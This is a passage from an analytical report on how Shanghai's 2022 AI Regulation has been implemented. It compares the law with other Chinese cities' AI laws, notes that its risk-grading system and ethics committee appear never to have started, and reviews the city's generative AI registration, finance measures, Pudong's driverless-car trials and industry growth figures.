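Other cities have followed with AI laws. Hangzhou's law on robots with embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) took effect on 1 May 2026. *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026), on the city's website, describes the law as the first of its kind. A deputy involved in the drafting said it had taken less than a year. The draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, resembles Shanghai's Regulation in structure, with chapters on infrastructure, innovation, industry and applications before one on safety. In July 2026, Hangzhou published a broader draft on the AI industry, which includes risk assessment and emergency response.

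Xiamen, another special economic zone, is closer to Shenzhen's model. Its draft AI law had a first reading on 26 August 2026, and 东南网's *厦门市人大常委会审议四部法规草案* (2026) reports a second on 21 October. The draft provides for supervision by category and grade, and for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, according to 厦门日报's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026). The article mentions neither a list of high-risk products nor prior disclosure. The general idea of graded supervision has clearly spread, but there is no good evidence that other cities have copied Shanghai's two tracks.

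Even shared wording is weak evidence that one city influenced another. Shenzhen's Article 10, Xiamen's draft and the national measures on generative AI all use the phrase "inclusive and prudent". It had already appeared in a 2019 State Council regulation on the business environment, which required officials to treat new technologies and industries that way and write suitable rules for each. Shanghai's Article 65 uses much of the same language about new technologies, industries and business models. The cities may each have been applying this national formula to AI.

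National regulators moved first on AI services on the internet, with the algorithm rules, and wrote the later rules without waiting for Shanghai's or Shenzhen's risk system to operate. This sequence does not fit the path from local pilots to national standards that Wang and colleagues traced, and it complicates the view of local laws as trials for a national one. Zheng Xuwei, an official of Xiamen's legislature, described Xiamen's draft this way, as local practice that explores a new model of governance. Shenzhen's official explanation also presents its law as legislative experience for the country.

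A scholars' draft of a national AI law also has two tracks, like Shanghai's regulation. Under *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in English from DigiChina, products on a national "negative list" would need a permit, and others would only need to file. The draft would also create a national AI authority to run the system, so companies would know where to apply, which they don't under Article 65. The scholars didn't necessarily take the idea from Shanghai, since China already used negative lists to regulate foreign investment.

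Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends legislating in stages, "moving fast in small steps", and notes that the wider effects of many new things take about ten years to become visible. City laws suit that approach because a mistake affects only one city and its legislature can correct it fairly quickly.

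## What has been done under it since October 2022?

Shanghai's officials have used the Regulation mainly to promote AI. The city issued a list of demonstration applications in 2023 and a large "AI+" plan in 2024, both expressly to implement the Regulation. The risk system in Article 65 seems never to have started. Officials do supervise the AI products of companies in Shanghai, but under national rules or, for driverless cars, a separate law for Pudong.

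### The missing rules on risk

Searches in Chinese found no public record of the implementing measures that Article 65 requires the municipal government to issue, and no list of high-risk products or AI sandbox under the article. The lack of a public record is fairly strong evidence that the measures have not been issued, because Chinese government bodies may not enforce general rules on companies without publishing them first. The city may have a draft, or departments may have internal guidance, but neither would bind a company.

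The Legislation Law gives the responsible body one year to issue detailed rules of this kind when a national law calls for them without setting a deadline. By that standard, Shanghai's measures would have been due in October 2023.

The city's own publicity also gives no sign of a working system. On 17 July 2026 a Shanghai news broadcast, 看看新闻's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), presented the city's approach to AI governance as a model for others. It described the high-risk list and the lighter track almost exactly as the 2022 text does, but gave no example of a listed product or a completed review. The item was short, but there was good reason to mention a working system if the city had one. A day earlier, 新华每日电讯 credited the Regulation with giving innovators room for trial and error, also without an example.

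It is harder to tell whether any department has drawn up a no-penalty list for AI, because a department could add AI cases to a general list without mentioning AI in the title. Shanghai has published no-penalty lists since 2019, starting with minor market violations. Article 65 permits a list for AI but does not require one, so departments without one would not be in breach.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The city market regulator's *上海市人工智能标准体系建设任务保障措施分工表* (上海市市场监督管理局, undated) divides the work of writing AI standards among departments, with safety governance among the priorities. A standard could define high risk, but someone in government would still have to run the reviews.

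### The ethics expert committee

The searches found no trace of the ethics expert committee either. Shanghai has two older expert bodies with similar names. One is the AI industry security committee, which the city set up on 2 July 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). It advises on matters such as major projects and security in key areas of use. At its first meeting it issued goals that included privacy protection, fair algorithms and clear responsibilities. These goals overlap with the ethics committee's duties, but the security committee predates the Regulation by three years and has no mandate under Article 66.

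The other is the AI strategy committee, which existed before the regulation. It met in the city's Lingang area on 26 February 2022, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022), and vice mayor Zhang Wei used that meeting to call for local AI legislation. *Shanghai Rolls out Regulations to Boost AI Development* (Zhong, 2022) nevertheless reported that Shanghai "will set up" a strategy committee under the new law.

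He Jifeng and Jiang Changjun, the director and deputy director of the security committee, also attended the strategy meeting as members. Shanghai therefore had experts who could have staffed an ethics committee. Officials may have thought the existing bodies were enough, though Article 66 provides for a dedicated one.

### What officials supervise in practice

A company that runs an online AI service in Shanghai is most likely to deal with the city's internet regulator. A company that offers its own generative model to the public generally goes through the national filing process (备案), but one that builds a service on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration (登记) with the local regulator.

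The numbers of filed models and registered services have both grown quickly. The city's science commission, 上海市科学技术委员会, counted 60 filed models by the end of 2024, and its report for 2025 gives 137. Registered services reached 196 by 30 June 2026, according to 新华每日电讯, and 264 by 9 November, according to 财联社's *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Registered services must display their registration number prominently or on their product page.

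The shopping chatbot from the earlier example would probably go through this process. The result resembles the Regulation's lighter track, but whether a service must be registered depends on whether it generates content for the public, while Article 65 sorts products by risk. The hospital's lung-scan software and a company's internal recruitment tool would normally not need to be registered, although either could do more harm than the shopping chatbot. The registration figures therefore show how many generative services Shanghai companies are bringing to market, but are little evidence of how Article 65 is being applied.

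Companies can get help with these duties at Mosu Space (模速空间), an incubator for large-model companies that opened in Xuhui district in 2023. 看看新闻 reported that the incubator was exploring Shanghai's first walk-in compliance guidance centre for large models, because companies had nothing to refer to when working out how to comply. The centre covers subjects from data security to algorithm filing, mostly governed by national law. Nothing in the broadcast suggests that it can approve a product or carry out the Regulation's compliance review.

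#### Banks and insurers

Finance has come closer to graded supervision. In September 2026 the Shanghai office of the national financial regulator issued 16 measures on AI in banks and insurers. Banks had mostly kept large models in back-office work such as risk control and research. The measures propose a pilot in which banks could gradually let customers use the models directly, in a controlled environment, for tasks such as asking about products or getting help with a transaction. 上观新闻's *上海金融监管局出台16条新政* (2026) explained that banks had held back partly because it was unclear how to comply and who would be responsible for mistakes.

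The pilot is still a proposal. According to 第一财经 (2026), the Shanghai office is to seek a place for the city in the national regulator's regional trials and connect the pilot with generative AI filing and registration. It will also study a graded supervision framework and explore tolerating errors to different degrees depending on the risk. This is much the same idea as Article 65, and it is still at the study stage four years later.

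The measures are firmer about outside suppliers. A bank that buys computing power, models or data processing must keep a list of approved suppliers and assess each model's weaknesses. It must also report important arrangements to the regulator in advance, including those that let a supplier store or process large amounts of sensitive customer data, as 第一财经 reported. The supplier list is separate from the Regulation's high-risk list. The press reports do not mention the Regulation as a basis for any of the 16 measures, and the office that issued the measures belongs to a national agency with its own powers.

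#### Driverless cars in Pudong

The best example of a working sandbox is Pudong's scheme for driverless cars. The district government issued detailed rules for it on 21 March 2023 (上海市浦东新区人民政府, *上海市浦东新区促进无驾驶人智能网联汽车创新应用规定实施细则*, 2023). A company goes through road tests, then trial runs with people or goods, then a trial service that may charge fares, before it can apply to run an ordinary commercial service.

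Each stage has its own entry test. Before a car may drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel, it must cover at least 1,000 kilometres on the proposed routes with a person in the driver's seat, without breaking traffic law or causing an accident. To join a trial taxi service, it must then complete 5,000 kilometres of driverless runs with passengers, including at least 20 runs that an independent tester chooses at random and supervises. Remote staff may trigger the car's safety procedures no more than once per 100 kilometres.

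The company also has to send the district live data on each car's position, speed and driving mode. After an accident, it has two hours to upload the recordings from at least the last 90 seconds, and two working days to produce an analysis. The district can suspend a company's trial until an independent tester confirms that it has fixed the problem, or end the trial.

A driverless-car company in Pudong knows which office to apply to, what it must prove and what could end its trial, unlike the makers of other AI products under Article 65. Article 50 of the Regulation calls for driverless trials in Pudong, but the district based its trial rules on Pudong's driverless-car law of November 2022 and did not cite the Regulation. The rules were due to expire on 31 December 2025, and it is unclear what replaced them.

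### Carrying out the promotional half

The economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) issued its list of demonstration applications, *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）*, on 20 December 2023. The list cites the Regulation in its first line and describes 21 uses of AI, including humanoid robots, port trucks and care for older people. Issuing the list fulfils a clear duty under Article 46. The list covers types of use and names no suppliers, so a start-up benefits only if a hospital or port then buys its product.

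One of the 21 uses on the city's promotional list is software that reads CT scans and other medical images to help doctors diagnose disease. This covers the lung-scan software, but its maker still cannot find out whether the product belongs on the high-risk list. Another entry, on marketing in finance, includes "intelligent differential pricing". Banks have legitimate reasons to charge riskier borrowers more, but Article 67 bans algorithmic price discrimination. The commission did not explain how to tell the two apart and set only a general condition that applications be safe and compliant.

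A year later the city went much further. On 20 December 2024 the municipal government's general office issued a plan to spread AI through the city's economy and public services, 上海市人民政府办公厅's *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024). The plan cites the Regulation alongside national policy on "AI+". It set several targets for the end of 2025:

- more than 100 EFLOPS of computing power for AI (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second);
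- about 50 demonstration projects with open industry datasets for training models;
- three to five incubators for large-model companies.

It is uncertain whether Shanghai met these targets. The science commission's report for 2025 describes a new platform linking the city's main computing centres and a new system that can join 2,000 AI chips by optical connections, but searches found no figure for total computing power to compare with the 100 EFLOPS target. Two incubator clusters, Mosu Space and Moli Community (模力社区) in Pudong, were already operating or under construction when the plan came out.

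Much of the plan builds on the Regulation's promotional articles. It promises cheaper electricity for computing centres, better subsidies for computing time and more application scenarios from state-owned enterprises. It also proposes to explore letting investors exchange computing power or training data for shares, which would require the kind of valuation that Pudong is asked to work out under Article 50. The plan calls for improvements to the city's public computing platform, so by then the city had at least begun the platform that Article 13 requires.

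The city's plan for implementing the Regulation across its departments leaves out the risk system. None of its 22 sections provides for a high-risk list, a compliance review, a sandbox or an ethics committee. The closest is a section on standards and a platform for testing large models, including agents and robots.

Other policies are less closely connected to the Regulation. Shanghai issued measures on large models in 2023 and a package to widen the use of AI in July 2025. MLex's *Shanghai moves to strengthen AI edge with new funding, industry incentives* described the package as part of the city's bid to become a national AI hub. It is unclear whether either policy cites the Regulation. Both support things that the Regulation also supports, but the city could have paid for them without it.

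Shanghai published several five-year plans in August 2026. The city plans to make AI one of its trillion-yuan industries and to build computing clusters in a large project, according to 人民网's *布局未来！上海连发多份AI相关“十五五”规划* (2026). 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市软件和信息服务业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the plan for software and information services, aims for an industry of 4 trillion yuan by 2030 and relies heavily on AI. The commission based this plan on the city's general five-year plan and did not name the Regulation as a basis. Evidently, even the department that the Regulation puts in charge can make AI policy without relying on it.

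### How much of the growth is due to the Regulation?

Shanghai's AI industry was worth 134 billion yuan in 2018, 380 billion in 2022 and more than 637 billion in 2025, according to 新华每日电讯. The Regulation took effect in the last quarter of 2022, so it contributed almost nothing to the growth between 2018 and 2022.

These figures show that the industry grew faster before the Regulation (about 30 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022) than after it (about 19 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025). The newspaper gives 39.5 per cent for 2025 alone, which implies only about 10 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024 if all the figures use the same definition. They may not, since the 2025 total covers only 394 companies above a certain size, and the newspaper doesn't say how officials counted in earlier years.

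Neither the slower average nor the jump in 2025 shows whether the Regulation worked, because both could have other causes. A larger industry usually grows more slowly, and the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in the same month that the Regulation took effect. The jump came as demand for AI was rising across China. Measuring the Regulation's effect would require comparing Shanghai with similar cities that had no such law.

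Shanghai had also been promoting AI for years by then. It issued its first AI guideline in November 2017 and 22 further measures in 2018, according to China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026). By the end of 2020 the city had 1,149 key AI companies, according to the commission's 2021 plan for the industry. Companies that grew under those policies were well placed to profit from the later boom even without a new law.

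The Regulation supports both industry clusters and grants. Infinigence AI had seven employees when it moved into a government-backed cluster in Xuhui, and more than 200 two years later. In Fan's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Xia Lixue, attributes this growth less to individual subsidies than to having computing power, suppliers and engineers close by. This is only one founder's view, but it suggests that the city's cluster helped more than its grants did.

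Several Shanghai AI companies have also gone public since late 2025, including the model developer MiniMax in Hong Kong in January 2026. Article 33 provides for departments to help companies list on Shanghai's technology board, so it does not directly apply to the Hong Kong listings.

### Inspections, court cases and amendments

The city legislature can check on a law after passing it. In September 2026 its Standing Committee heard the results of an inspection of preschool education, according to *市人大常委会会议昨起召开* (2026) in 解放日报, the city's Party newspaper. In November the committee's leaders heard studies of how the city carries out its regulations on civil defence and national defence education, according to 解放日报's *听取法规草案审议意见报告等* (2026). Searches found no similar inspection of the AI Regulation. An inspection would be the obvious occasion for legislators to ask the municipal government what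 became of the implementing measures.

It is also unclear whether any court or department has relied on the Regulation in a case. Examples are probably few, partly because a department that punishes a company has to rely on another law and may cite only that law in its decision. Chinese courts can cite local regulations in civil judgments, so a customer could invoke the ban on discrimination in Article 67. But under the Civil Code, a breach of a local regulation does not by itself void a contract, and courts publish only some of their judgments.

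No proposal to amend the Regulation has surfaced. The Standing Committee considered ten drafts in September 2026 and eleven in November, none of which concerned the Regulation. *分组审议11项法规草案等 市人大常委会会议继续举行* (王, 2026) describes drafts on subjects such as parks, telecom fraud and domestic services. The five items that the committee passed on 20 November dealt with development zones, commercial mediation in Pudong, the commercial use of research, farming and taxis (王, 2026, *助力上海“五个中心”建设 市人大常委会会议表决通过5件法规和决定等*).

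The city's Communist Party committee may yet prompt a change. At a meeting on 24 July 2026, it adopted an opinion on making Shanghai a leader in developing and governing AI. The meeting's resolution, *十二届上海市委九次全会决议* (2026), calls for better evaluation of AI, stronger safety supervision and better legal safeguards for innovation. It does not mention the Regulation or say whether these safeguards would require a new law.
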